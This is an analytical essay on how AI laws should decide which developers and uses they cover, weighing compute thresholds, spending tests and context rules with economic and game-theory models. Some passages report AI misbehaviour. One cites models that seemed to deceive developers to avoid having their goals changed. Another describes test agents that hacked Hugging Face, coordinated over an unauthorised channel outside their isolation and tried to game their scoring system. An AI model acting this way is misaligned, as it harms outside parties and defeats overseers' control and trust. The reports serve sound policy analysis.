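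Two years later, one company trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold. An equally capable model would have taken 1.8 × 10^26 operations with the older methods, so the new model is more capable than any that existed when the law passed. Another company uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations and is covered by the law, although its model is ordinary by then, since the largest run has reached 1.6 × 10^27, about 13 times as much.

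If the law was meant to find dangerous capabilities, missing the first model is clearly an error. If the danger comes from what a model can do, the second company's model is riskier than those the legislature had in mind, so the law should cover it, and legislators should lower the threshold to include the first company too. But if society has since learned to defend itself against models of that kind, perhaps with the help of better ones, the second company may not need special duties, and legislators should raise the threshold.

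Erben and colleagues recognise that these considerations conflict, but they recommend raising the EU's threshold to 10^26. They would use compute only to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models and would stop trying to track a fixed level of capability. Their reasons are partly practical, since a regulator can thoroughly evaluate only a limited number of models. The Commission had not taken this advice by July 2026.

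Defining the threshold relative to the largest training run so far would keep the number of covered models steadier. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest would apply to a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, though the yearly intervals run from 6 to 35. This would solve the regulator's workload problem, but it would make the rule more likely to miss dangerous models, because the threshold would rise as the compute needed for a dangerous capability fell.

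Ball described the same difficulty in Hyperdimensional in 2024. He argued that a threshold that rises as frontier models use more compute covers only the largest companies, while smaller developers soon reach the same capability with less compute. If the threshold stays at 10^26, it eventually covers much of the industry. He thought a rising threshold would add little, since the largest companies already tested their models extensively. That objection is weaker against laws such as SB 53, which hold large companies to their own published frameworks.

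The mid-2025 list has examples of both errors. The models above 10^25 operations include Inflection-2, a 2023 language model that others had long overtaken, and video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, which may not count as general-purpose models. OpenAI's small reasoning models were probably below the threshold. Epoch AI found no image generator above it either, and the well-known Stable Diffusion 3 used less than 10^23 operations. A compute threshold set for language models will therefore miss image generators, however harmful their output.

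### Disputes over what to count

A model's training compute can also change with the accounting rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan list several questions that a law must answer:

- **Synthetic data.** Should the total include the computation that other models used to generate training data?
- **Failed runs.** Training often breaks down partway and restarts from a saved copy. Should the lost work count, and should an experimental technique that brought no improvement?
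- **Continual learning.** If a model goes on learning after release, does all the computation used to run it become training compute?
- **Automated research.** If a covered model discovers a much more efficient way to train, should a new model that uses the discovery also be covered, even if its own compute is below the threshold?

A model's compute total can depend heavily on whether it includes the compute used to generate training data. In the extreme case of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and learning from it took about 10^11, according to Erben and colleagues. Including the generated games makes the total more than 500 times larger.

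They propose to count a computation if it directly updates the finished model's parameters, or if it creates training material that depends on the current state of the model. The computation behind AlphaGo Zero's games would count because the games were tailored to the program as it learned, but generating synthetic text that any developer could reuse would not. This rule is narrower than the AI Act's approach to synthetic data. Computation lost in a failed run would probably not count either, since it doesn't affect the finished model.

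Continual learning makes it harder to decide which compute to count. Counting all of it would eventually put almost any widely used model above the threshold, and the total would then measure popularity more than capability. Counting none of the compute used after release would ignore real improvements. Any compromise needs a legal boundary between training and use, which developers are blurring.

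Even with agreed rules, different measurement methods give different results. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates, one based on the chips and the other on the model's design, and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Suppose one method gives 8 × 10^25 and the other 1.12 × 10^26. Only the second estimate would make the model a frontier model under American law. They propose that developers report both figures and take the geometric mean, which here is about 9.5 × 10^25, just below the threshold. This gives a clear rule for classifying the model, but it doesn't show that the model is any safer than one at 1.05 × 10^26.

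Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that all these questions have answers. They object that lawmakers would have to settle them in technical detail while the technology keeps changing, and that different states might settle them differently.

### Company size and the DeepSeek objection

There is less evidence on company size. Neither critics nor defenders of size thresholds offer anything like the 231-model comparison for revenue or research spending, so both sides argue mostly from examples.

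Bommasani and colleagues consider general company thresholds "generally undesirable" for AI, for two reasons. First, small companies can build influential and possibly risky models, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek has shown, and even OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI may look small by conventional measures such as headcount. Second, a size threshold can cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI, because total size doesn't measure how much of a company's business involves AI.

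The second reason is a weak argument against Ball and Ramakrishnan's test, which counts only spending on advanced AI research, and against the three state laws, which never impose a duty on a company because of its revenue alone. Bommasani and colleagues warn against "customary" measures that ignore the specifics of the AI industry, which does not rule out a spending test like Ball and Ramakrishnan's.

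The DeepSeek example is a stronger objection to company-size thresholds, but it also counts against compute thresholds. Bommasani and colleagues named DeepSeek's R1 among the most capable models of March 2025, yet none of the 33 models that Epoch AI placed above 10^25 operations a few months later came from DeepSeek. They also named Alibaba's QwQ-32B, which has 32 billion parameters and, by the standard formula, would need about 52 trillion tokens of training data to reach 10^25, more than three times as many as Llama 3.1 405B used. A legislature worried about developers like these would gain little by switching from company size to compute, unless it set the compute threshold much lower.

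A trigger based on a company's spending covers the company's activities as a whole, including small but capable models that a compute trigger may miss. It would cover such a model from a large developer like OpenAI, but it would not cover capable models from small developers.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers would need rules of their own even if dangerous capabilities spread widely, but they concede that a company trigger might then not be enough by itself. They write that they "do not have any very good answer" for how to regulate dangerous systems behind the frontier.

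They consider three possibilities. A second company-based law could cover developers behind the frontier, but only while there were few enough of them to supervise, and they doubt that would last. Governments could restrict who may possess or use powerful models, but this would seriously reduce personal liberty and might not work unless other countries cooperated. They most firmly support investing heavily in protecting critical infrastructure, partly with the help of frontier models. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar position on this, though they start from a much less alarming view of AI.

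### How far behind the frontier the danger spreads

How much that concession matters depends on how quickly other developers catch up. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a useful measure of this.

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to Epoch AI. The gap has averaged 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

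The gap looks a little wider in cyberattacks, one of the abilities that frontier laws are meant to address. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was four to seven months behind the frontier. AISI's earlier internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months. In October, an entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind. The two organisations used different tests, so the October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened since July.

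A lag of a few months can still mean a large difference in capability. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release but was "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. That April, when Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 appeared, AISI had recorded some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen.

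The compute thresholds may cover developers that are catching up. Epoch AI estimated that an earlier Z.ai model, GLM-4-Plus, used 3.6 × 10^25 operations in training, which is above the EU's threshold but below the American one. Whether a law covers such a developer may depend on which threshold it uses.

If the recent gap persists, a rule that stops the largest companies from releasing a dangerous capability to the public will delay its spread by perhaps half a year, unless the rule also covers the developers that trail them. That half year is more useful as a warning period. If a frontier developer's tests show that models can now break into a certain kind of network, a regulator who learns of the results has a few months to get those networks repaired before anyone can download a model that does the same.

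## Whether risk can be controlled at the point of use

Deployment-context triggers can prevent only the harms that deployers, or the firms that sell them AI for a particular use, can notice and stop. The owner of a network can repair it after a frontier developer warns of a problem, but an employer that rents a deceptive model cannot retrain it.

| Harm | Who can detect it | When | What the deployer can do |
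|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool is biased against women | The software firm and the employer | Before sale, and after the tool has ranked enough applicants | Stop using the tool and reconsider rejected applicants |
| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | The developer | Before release and, if it hosts the model, during use | Nothing, if the user is the attacker |
| A model deceives its users | The developer, with difficulty | During or after training | Limit what the model can do without approval |
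| Agents break into outside systems during a test | The developer and the organisation they attack | During the test | Nothing, because a test has no deployer |

### Bias, weapons and deception

In the earlier example, a logistics company's software ranked 400 job applicants, and the recruiter read only the top 20 CVs. Suppose half the applicants were women but only 4 of the top 20 were. If the ranking were unrelated to sex, the chance of 4 or fewer women reaching the top 20 would be less than 1%. The men may have had more relevant experience, so the count doesn't prove that the tool is biased, but it gives the company good reason to compare the CVs. The company can also undo some of the harm by reconsidering the women it rejected.

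The software firm can look for bias before it sells the tool, for instance by scoring pairs of invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. But it can't test the tool on the people who will apply to each employer that buys it, and an applicant sees only her own rejection. The employer is therefore well placed to detect bias, though it may not look unless the law requires it to.

Ball and Ramakrishnan object that Texas's HB 1709 would have made businesses answer technical questions about their AI systems that even expert researchers might struggle with. This objection is stronger against a duty to explain the model than against a duty to check its results, because an employer can compare how many men and women reach the shortlist without knowing how the software works.

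Someone seeking help with a biological weapon is both the user and the attacker, so the developer has to act first. Before release, it can test its model for dangerous knowledge. If it runs the model on its own computers, it can also watch for suspicious requests and close accounts, but it can do neither for downloaded copies of an open-weight model. The physical controls that Narayanan and Kapoor favour would apply to laboratory suppliers and others outside the AI industry.

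Testing each model separately may also miss the danger of using them together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer that keeps dangerous biological data out of its most capable agent but also has a weaker model trained on some of it. Each model might look acceptable alone, while someone who used both could get serious help. A customer who sees only one of them could not discover this.

Deception is the hardest case for context triggers. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite preliminary experiments in which advanced models seemed to deceive their developers to avoid having their goals changed, though researchers dispute whether models would behave this way in ordinary use. Such a tendency would form during training, and users could do little to detect it. The user might also be the victim, for example if a model tried to blackmail or defraud her.

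The developer has better access to the model than a deployer does, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think a model's abilities and tendencies are hardest to determine during training. A deployer can at least limit the damage. If a bank lets a model prepare payments but has an employee approve each one, it can stop some frauds without knowing whether the model is honest. This protection weakens if the bank gives the model more authority or if the model can mislead the employee.

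Ball and Ramakrishnan favour regulating the largest developers partly because they expect those companies to build and control the most widely used systems. If other companies end up controlling those systems, the same reasoning will support duties for them too.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing spent several days hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work in separate, isolated environments, but they coordinated the attack on a shared message board that OpenAI had not authorised, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They also tried to make the test's scoring system accept results that they had obtained by cheating. METR, which evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI, where they and Greenblatt, a researcher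 from Redwood Research, worked for a total of six days. Greenblatt's summary of the same title (2026) puts the number of agents at about 1,200.

The attack came from a developer's own test, so there was no deployer to prevent it. Hugging Face could defend its systems, but only OpenAI could decide how to run and contain the test. A rule that applies only once a customer uses the model would take effect too late to prevent this kind of harm. A law triggered by compute or spending could cover the developer in time, but it would also need to impose duties on the developer's internal conduct.

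Finding the cause also requires access to the developer. The Decoder reports that METR has urged independent investigations into whether particular training runs encouraged the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Outsiders could not determine either by examining Hugging Face's systems alone. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

The incident shows that rules on use cannot be the only protection against models that can act by themselves. It is weak evidence about everyday uses, because large numbers of agents in a hacking test are very different from a program that ranks CVs. The attack doesn't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary work, and it doesn't make an employer less able to notice that a hiring tool rejects too many women.

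### How a weak rule can lower safety

For harms like hiring bias, the developer of the underlying model and the firm that adapts it can both do something. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use a mathematical model to ask which of them the law should regulate. The events happen in this order:

1. The regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, for the specialist that adapts its model, or for both.
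2. The two firms agree how to divide the revenue.
3. The developer builds a general-purpose model with some level of safety.
4. The specialist adapts the model for its customers and can add more safety.
5. The product earns revenue, which the firms share as agreed.

Either firm can refuse to take part, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, safety is a single number, revenue equals the product's final safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose the firms have agreed to split the revenue equally:

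Developer's profit = ½ × final safety − (developer's safety)²

Specialist's profit = ½ × final safety − (final safety − developer's safety)²

Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 to safety, because any further increase would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue. Final safety is 0.5, and each firm earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.

Now suppose the law requires the specialist's product to reach a safety level of 0.4 and places no requirement on the developer. The firms already reach 0.5 without the rule, but the rule lets the developer leave all the safety work to the specialist. If the developer adds nothing, the specialist must add the full 0.4, which costs it 0.16. The specialist still earns 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04, so it stays in the market. The developer earns 0.2 without spending anything, slightly more than before, and final safety falls to 0.4.

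The developer would not have cut back without the law. The specialist would still have added only 0.25, so revenue would have fallen and the developer's profit would have dropped to 0.125. The legal minimum makes the specialist fill enough of the gap that the developer can raise its profit by cutting back.

The same formulas give the results for other rules:

| Legal minimum | Developer's safety | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
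|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Specialist 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| Specialist 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 | 0.414 | 0 |
| Developer 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| Developer 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

When both firms must meet a minimum (last row), safety doubles and both earn more than without regulation. They could not reach this result by agreement alone, because once the developer had paid for its extra safety, the specialist would make more money by adding less than it had promised. The law makes the promise credible, and Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation.

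Laufer and colleagues prove that, for any division of revenue that gives both firms a share, some weak safety minimum for specialists will reduce safety. In their example, a minimum of 0.49 lowers safety from 0.50 to 0.49. With an equal split, this happens only for minimums between 0.375 and 0.5. Below 0.375 the developer would rather keep investing, and at 0.5 or above a rule that both firms obey can't reduce safety. The range is wider when the developer gets more of the revenue.

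This is an argument against weak rules for specialists more than against regulating use in general. A strict minimum of 1 for the specialist alone produces as much safety as the rule for both firms, but it leaves the specialist with no profit. A regulator that knew what level firms already achieve could also keep the rule from backfiring by setting the minimum above it.

The result depends on several assumptions. The proof covers costs that rise with the square of the safety added, though the authors expect it to extend to steeper cost curves. It also assumes that customers will pay more for a safer product, since otherwise the developer would have no voluntary investment to withdraw. The result is therefore less relevant to harms that fall on people other than the customer, such as attacks with biological weapons. Finally, it assumes that the specialist can replace whatever safety the developer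 leaves out. An employer can correct some of the bias in a hiring tool, for example, but can't train a rented model to stop being deceptive.

### A market in which weak rules do not backfire

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) finds no backfiring in a model with one AI provider and several competing customers. His example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot, which might give a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such accidents cost the agencies money, and both the agencies and the provider can make them less common by collecting more data for safety training. The provider invests first. Each agency then negotiates its fee, decides how much safety training to add, and competes for customers.

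Suppose each agency finds it worthwhile to have 100 units of safety training in total, and the provider supplies 40, so the agency adds 60. In this illustration, minimums have the following effects:

- **80 units for the agencies' finished chatbots.** Nothing changes, because they already have 100.
- **120 units for the finished chatbots.** The total rises to 120. The provider supplies at least as much as before, and the agencies add whatever is missing.
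- **70 units for the provider.** The agencies cut their own share from 60 to 30, and the total stays at 100.
- **130 units for the provider.** The agencies add nothing, and the total rises to 130.

None of these rules lowers the total, but a rule for the provider may still be useful because one investment by the provider improves every agency's chatbot. Tsoy finds that the provider may invest less than would be best for the industry, since its fees don't fully reward it for that benefit. But a very strict minimum could drive the provider out of the market or lead the agencies to stop using AI.

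Tsoy attributes the difference in results to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. Going by the formulas, a more specific reason is that Laufer and colleagues' specialist adds the same amount of safety however little the developer has done, unless a law requires more. Tsoy's agencies aim for a certain total, so they make up for a careless provider even without a law. Tsoy's provider also negotiates its fees after it has invested, so an agency can pay less for a model that needs more work.

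A large bank with its own testing team may behave like Tsoy's agencies. A small employer that buys hiring software probably can't tell how much safety work the developer has done, and so can't make up for what is missing. A weak rule aimed only at such employers seems more likely to backfire.

Tsoy also considers who should pay for accidents. If the law moves part of the agencies' existing liability to the provider, neither side changes its safety investment, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. This result holds only if the provider and the agencies negotiate over safety investment as well as price, so it would be less reliable where customers accept the provider's standard terms.

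The model leaves out catastrophic risks. It also assumes that the agencies are alike, that AI doesn't let one of them drive out the others, and that regulators enforce the rules perfectly. Tsoy's findings therefore apply to bad advice and offensive output, but have little bearing on biological weapons or agents that attack during tests.

### Restricting use by sector

A regulator can also decide which industries may use a technology. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models an economy in which every sector can switch to a new technology such as generative AI. The new technology's productivity grows faster than the old one's, but it may turn out to have widespread harmful uses, which the paper calls a disaster. Some of the sectors that had already switched could not then switch back.

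Each year without an AI disaster makes one seem less likely, so society does best to adopt AI gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage. Private firms adopt it too soon because they would bear only part of the damage.

The government could correct this with a different tax on each sector's use of the technology:

Tax = yearly chance of disaster × chance that the sector can't switch back × lasting damage its firms would not bear

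In one of Acemoglu and Lensman's illustrations, the yearly chance starts at 1%, and the chance of being unable to switch back is 50%. In a sector where the yearly damage would be five times output, firms would bear about 2.24 times output themselves and leave 2.76 to everyone else. With future damage growing by 2.6% a year and discounted at 4%, the part they ignore is worth about 197 times a year's output:

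0.01 × 0.5 × 197 ≈ 0.99

The tax would take almost everything the sector produces with the technology. Where the damage would be only 1.5 times output, the same calculation gives a tax of about 10%.

A regulator would need detailed information about every sector to set a separate tax for each. A single tax can work just as well, but only if the sectors that could do the most social damage are also the ones whose firms would lose the most. Acemoglu and Lensman give social media as a possible exception, since AI-generated disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. Suppose the technology could cause damage of 5 times output in social media, of which the companies would bear 1.2, and damage of 2 times output in insurance, of which insurers would bear 1.8. Under any single tax, social media companies would adopt the technology no later than insurers, although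 they could do much more harm with it.

A temporary ban can change that order. The government would keep the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk of disaster had fallen, and let firms in other sectors decide whether to adopt it. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some ban of this kind is better than no regulation if firms in every sector would bear less than the full damage. Their proof also assumes that the technology's advantage and the chance of being unable to switch back are the same in every sector. Combining a ban with a single tax generally works better than either alone.

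Of the three models, this one gives the strongest formal support for context triggers, but it rests on two further assumptions. The first is that people learn about the danger at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. If regulators learn about medical AI mainly by watching hospitals use it, a complete ban would delay the evidence they need to lift it, and small trials might be better. The second is that damage comes only from sectors that have adopted the technology, but a ban on AI in hospitals or banks would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

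## What coordination theory predicts under each design

A firm deciding how much to spend on safety has to guess what its rivals will spend. If it delays a product for three months of testing and they don't, it may lose customers permanently, but nobody falls behind if they all test. A law can therefore influence a firm through penalties and by changing what it expects its rivals to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's choices, helps compare how different triggers affect those expectations.

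### When safety spending is a coordination game

In a hypothetical market, two firms each decide whether to do thorough safety work on a new model or skip it. If both do the work, customers come to trust the technology and each firm earns 4. A firm that does the work while its rival skips it gets to market too late and earns 0. A firm that skips the work earns 3 whatever its rival does.

| What the firm earns | If its rival is safe | If its rival skips |
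|---|---|---|
| Firm is safe | 4 | 0 |
| Firm skips | 3 | 3 |

Game theorists call an outcome an equilibrium if no player could gain by changing only its own choice. Leaving aside random choices, this example has two equilibria, one where both firms are safe and one where both skip, because each firm does best by matching its rival. That makes it a coordination game, in which each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

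Both firms would prefer joint safety, but a firm that chooses safety earns nothing if its rival skips it. A firm that thinks its rival will be safe with probability p expects to earn 4p by being safe and 3 by skipping, so it needs to be at least 75% confident in its rival to choose safety. Two firms that are each 70% confident in the other will both skip.

Now suppose that a firm that skips while its rival is safe earns 5, because it takes the careful firm's customers. Skipping then pays more whatever the rival does (5 against 4, or 3 against 0), which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Clear expectations don't help, because a firm that is certain its rival will be safe still does better by skipping. *A Focal Point Theory of Expressive Law* (McAdams, 2000) explains that the right expectations alone can solve a coordination problem, but solving a problem like the prisoner's dilemma requires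 changing the payoffs.

A penalty can make joint safety an equilibrium. If the penalty for skipping is 1.5, a firm earns 3.5 by skipping against a safe rival, which is less than the 4 it would earn by being safe. Joint skipping also remains an equilibrium, so the penalty has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Each firm again needs to be 75% confident that its rival will be safe before it chooses safety itself.

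Repeated dealings can have a similar effect, because firms that compete for years can punish a rival for cutting corners by doing the same. But they first have to agree on what counts as cutting corners. McAdams and Nadler (2008), in *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, give the example of people who fish in the same bay. They could prevent overfishing by limiting licences, catches or fishing days. Each might prefer a different rule, but no rule works unless they all follow it.

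### Which game AI firms are playing

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race for a large prize. Firms that ignore safety precautions move faster but risk a disaster that wipes out their gains. Suppose these firms are 1.5 times as fast, and the prize is so large that other income hardly matters. Once the chance of disaster exceeds about 33%, firms in the model would be better off if they all took precautions. But firms that copy whatever earns their competitors the most end up taking precautions only if the chance exceeds about 78%. Han and colleagues call the range between these two thresholds the dilemma zone.

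In the model, this zone contains both kinds of game. Let the prize be worth 1 per month of a race run at the safe speed. If both firms are safe, each can expect 0.5. A firm that skips against a safe rival wins sooner, and always wins unless it has a disaster, so it can expect 1.5 × (1 − chance of disaster). This is more than 0.5 when the chance of disaster is below about 67%, so in that range a firm gains by skipping even if it fully trusts its rival.

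| Chance that skipping leads to disaster | Situation |
|---|---|
| Below 33% | Both firms earn more if both skip |
| 33% to 67% | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 67% to 78% | Coordination game in which a firm unsure of its rival should skip |
| Above 78% | Coordination game in which a firm unsure of its rival should be safe |

On these assumptions, clear expectations alone would rarely lead firms to act safely in a short race for a huge prize, because the chance of disaster would have to be above 67%. They are more likely to work in long races, where steady income matters more than the prize. In Han and colleagues' simulations of such races with a 60% chance of disaster, safe firms came to outnumber unsafe ones.

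Han and colleagues warn that when the risk is low, regulation could do harm by slowing firms down. But they measure welfare by what the racing firms earn. If a disaster would mostly hurt people outside the race, regulation could be worthwhile at a much lower risk.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes a problem closer to the prisoner's dilemma. The whole industry would benefit if companies prepared to respond together when safety measures fail, but each company would bear the cost of its own preparations, so companies prepare too little. Mengesha proposes that companies commit to responses in advance and share their plans for responding to particular warnings. This would help companies that want to act together, but by itself it would not give a company a reason to pay for its share of the preparations.

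### How a penalty changes the odds

In the original two-firm example, suppose a law covers both firms and imposes a penalty of 1.5 on each firm that skips safety. A firm that skips now keeps only 1.5, so safety is worth choosing if 4p is at least 1.5. The firm therefore needs to be only 37.5% confident that its rival will be safe, down from 75%. Both firms skipping is still an equilibrium, because a firm that is safe alone earns 0. Only a penalty above 3 would make safety the better choice whatever the rival did.

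Game theorists often use risk dominance to judge which equilibrium is more likely. For each equilibrium, they calculate how much each of the two firms would lose by departing from it alone, then multiply the two losses. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant, meaning that each firm has more reason to choose it when unsure what the other will do.

| Who faces the penalty of 1.5 | Product for joint safety | Product for joint skipping | Risk-dominant outcome |
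|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 1 × 1 = 1 | 3 × 3 = 9 | Skipping |
| Both firms | 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 | 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 | Safety |
| One firm | 2.5 × 1 = 2.5 | 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 | Skipping |

If the law exempts one firm, that firm still needs to be 75% confident that its rival will be safe before it chooses safety itself. The firm that faces the penalty knows this, so it has less reason to expect the exempt firm to be safe.

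Any threshold that falls between competitors has the weakness of covering only some of them. Suppose two companies sell software that summarises patients' notes, and one trained its model with 2 × 10^26 operations and the other with 5 × 10^25. A threshold of 10^26 applies only to the first, whereas a context trigger for medical uses could cover both. If both had trained their models with more than 10^26 operations, the compute threshold would also cover both.

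A legislature could also raise the penalty. In the example, safety becomes risk-dominant when the penalty exceeds 1 if both firms face it, or 2 if only one does. If only one firm is covered and the penalty exceeds 3, that firm chooses safety whatever the other does. The exempt firm then chooses safety too, because it earns 4 instead of 3. So in a coordination game, a strict enough rule for the largest developers could make smaller ones safer as well. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, the exempt firm would instead skip safety, take the careful firm's customers and earn 5.

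Firms must also expect the regulator to catch unsafe work. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds private regulators to the race model and lets firms see how good their regulator is before they choose whether to take safety precautions. At some intermediate levels of risk, all firms taking precautions and all firms skipping them can both be equilibria, and a regulator that is likely enough to detect unsafe work can move firms from skipping precautions to taking them. Paying regulators only for the violations they catch works badly, because firms behave well when they see that their regulator is vigilant, so vigilant regulators earn little. Bova and colleagues propose paying regulators unless they miss a violation they should have found.

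### How a rule can become a focal point

In the examples so far, each firm's confidence in its rival was assumed. The economist Thomas Schelling studied where such confidence comes from. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he asked people where and when they would go to meet someone in New York without a prior arrangement. More than half chose Grand Central Station and almost all chose noon, McAdams reports. When people tried to name the same positive number as a partner, 40% picked 1. Schelling called such choices focal points. They stand out, and each person expects the other to notice that they do.

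People reason their way to a focal point rather than just naming the first thing that comes to mind. In a later experiment that McAdams describes, researchers asked 88 people to name any flower, and 35% said "rose". Another 90 people earned more if their answer matched a partner's, and 67% said "rose".

The philosopher David Lewis used a similar idea to explain conventions, patterns of behaviour such as driving on the right that people follow because they expect others to. His account relies on common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on without end. McAdams thinks that in practice people only need to expect the same outcome and have some reason to believe that others expect it too.

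McAdams argues that law can create focal points. In a new country with no driving customs, a law requiring people to drive on the right would work even without penalties, because each driver would expect the others to obey and would want to avoid a crash. Schelling made a similar point earlier about a bystander who directs traffic after the lights fail. Each driver would like to go first, but a driver who sees the bystander wave the other car through will stop, because they expect it to move.

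McAdams and Nadler list several conditions that this effect depends on. The people concerned must share some interest in coordinating. The law must be public and clear enough for most of them to read it the same way, and no stronger focal point, such as an established custom, can favor different behavior. If AI firms already expect each other to release models quickly, a new safety law has to overcome that expectation.

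### Experiments on law as a focal point

Simple messages can have large effects when players want the same thing. In one experiment that McAdams cites, players had to match each other on one of three options. When the experimenters suggested an option, the coordination rate rose from 40% to 98%. Messages also work when players' interests conflict. McAdams and Nadler (2003), in *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance*, found that a message steered players towards the outcome it named even when players could see that a random device had chosen that outcome.

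Their 2008 study, *Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law*, tested the effect of law. A law can change behaviour because people respect it or fear punishment. To separate these effects from the law's effect as a focal point, McAdams and Nadler gave each participant either a coordination game or a prisoner's dilemma, with or without a legal rule that favoured the other side. Respect for law could change behaviour in both games, but a focal point should change it only in the coordination game. Neither experiment included a penalty for ignoring the rule.

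In the first experiment, 361 participants each imagined a dispute with someone called Morgan over a cat that both claimed to own. The two had to decide at the same time whether to insist or give in. In the coordination version, the cat would disappear and might die if both insisted, which was the worst outcome for both. In the prisoner's dilemma version, the cat would go to a responsible new owner if both insisted, so insisting was always the better choice. Some participants learned that the law gave Morgan the cat but that neither the police nor the courts would enforce this.

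In the second experiment, 92 law students imagined negotiating a contract in which each side wanted a different remedy if the other broke the deal. The legal rule was a default that the parties could replace. In the coordination version, both sides preferred either remedy to having no contract.

| Dispute and game | Insisted without the legal rule | Insisted with it | Fall in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
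| Cat, coordination game | 44% | 27% | 17 |
| Cat, prisoner's dilemma | 66% | 64% | 2 |
| Contract, coordination game | 72% | 42% | 30 |
| Contract, prisoner's dilemma | 90% | 78% | 12 |

Subtracting the fall in the prisoner's dilemma from the fall in the coordination game gives an estimated focal effect of 15 points for the cat and 18 for the contract. The cat estimate is uncertain because the difference in law's effect between the two games was not statistically significant (p = 0.12), although it was significant in the smaller contract experiment. Law also seemed to have almost no effect on the 97 participants in the cat experiment who said they chose the outcome they thought was deserved.

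These results support the idea that a legal rule can change behaviour by changing expectations, but they transfer less well to AI firms. Participants made one hypothetical choice, while companies make many decisions with large sums at stake and can watch each other over time. The rules in the experiments also required one side to yield to the other, whereas a safety law requires all the firms it covers to do the same thing, and the danger is that one firm complies while the others don't. Neither experiment compared a numerical rule with a rule about use, so they don't show which trigger would be the stronger focal point.

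### What a shared rule needs

Much of the pressure on a firm to obey a rule may come from customers, insurers and business partners, who also have to coordinate. Hadfield and Weingast (2011), in *What is Law?*, model this with one seller and two buyers. The seller can save money by cheating a buyer, and buyers can punish the seller only by not buying for one period. Hadfield and Weingast assume that both buyers must do this to deter the seller.

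For example, suppose a buyer pays 10 and an honest delivery costs the seller 5.5, for a profit of 4.5. The seller values next period's profit at 90% of today's. If it cheats one of its two buyers and only that buyer boycotts it, it saves 5.5 and loses 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05, so cheating is more profitable. If both buyers boycott it, it loses 8.1, so honesty is more profitable.

A buyer who was not cheated must therefore give up a purchase to punish the seller, which is worthwhile only if the other buyer does the same. But the buyers may disagree about what counts as cheating. They need an institution that classifies conduct for both of them, and each must be confident that the other will rely on it.

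*Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) derives the features such an institution needs. Its rules should be public, clear, stable, general and independent of who applies them. Only a little ambiguity is tolerable, because a buyer has to predict how the institution will classify a delivery and be confident that the other buyer and the seller will predict the same.

Coordination is only part of the problem, because buyers lose something when they punish the seller. Each buyer will join in only if the shared rules protect enough of what that buyer cares about. Even clear rules would lose the support they need if they served one buyer and ignored the other.

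A compute threshold has several of these features, since it is public and general and its meaning doesn't depend on who reads it. But it determines only which developers have duties. If those duties are vague, two hospitals deciding whether to stop buying from a developer would still have to agree on whether its testing was good enough, so much of their coordination problem would remain.

A rule on use can have the same features without a numerical threshold. Hadfield and Weingast accept that nobody can write rules for every case in advance, so they want an authority that can settle ambiguities for everyone, hear new arguments and publish its reasoning. If a regulator regularly published decisions on which medical tools a law covers, hospitals and developers could learn to predict later decisions. That would take time, while a developer can immediately compare a planned training run with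 a compute threshold.

### When firms doubt who is covered

Suppose a context trigger covers both firms in the original example, but its wording is unclear. One firm thinks the rule covers it, so it expects the penalty of 1.5 if it skips safety. Let q be the chance that its rival also thinks it is covered and complies. The firm earns 4q on average by complying and 1.5 after the penalty by skipping, so it does at least as well by complying if q is at least 0.375.

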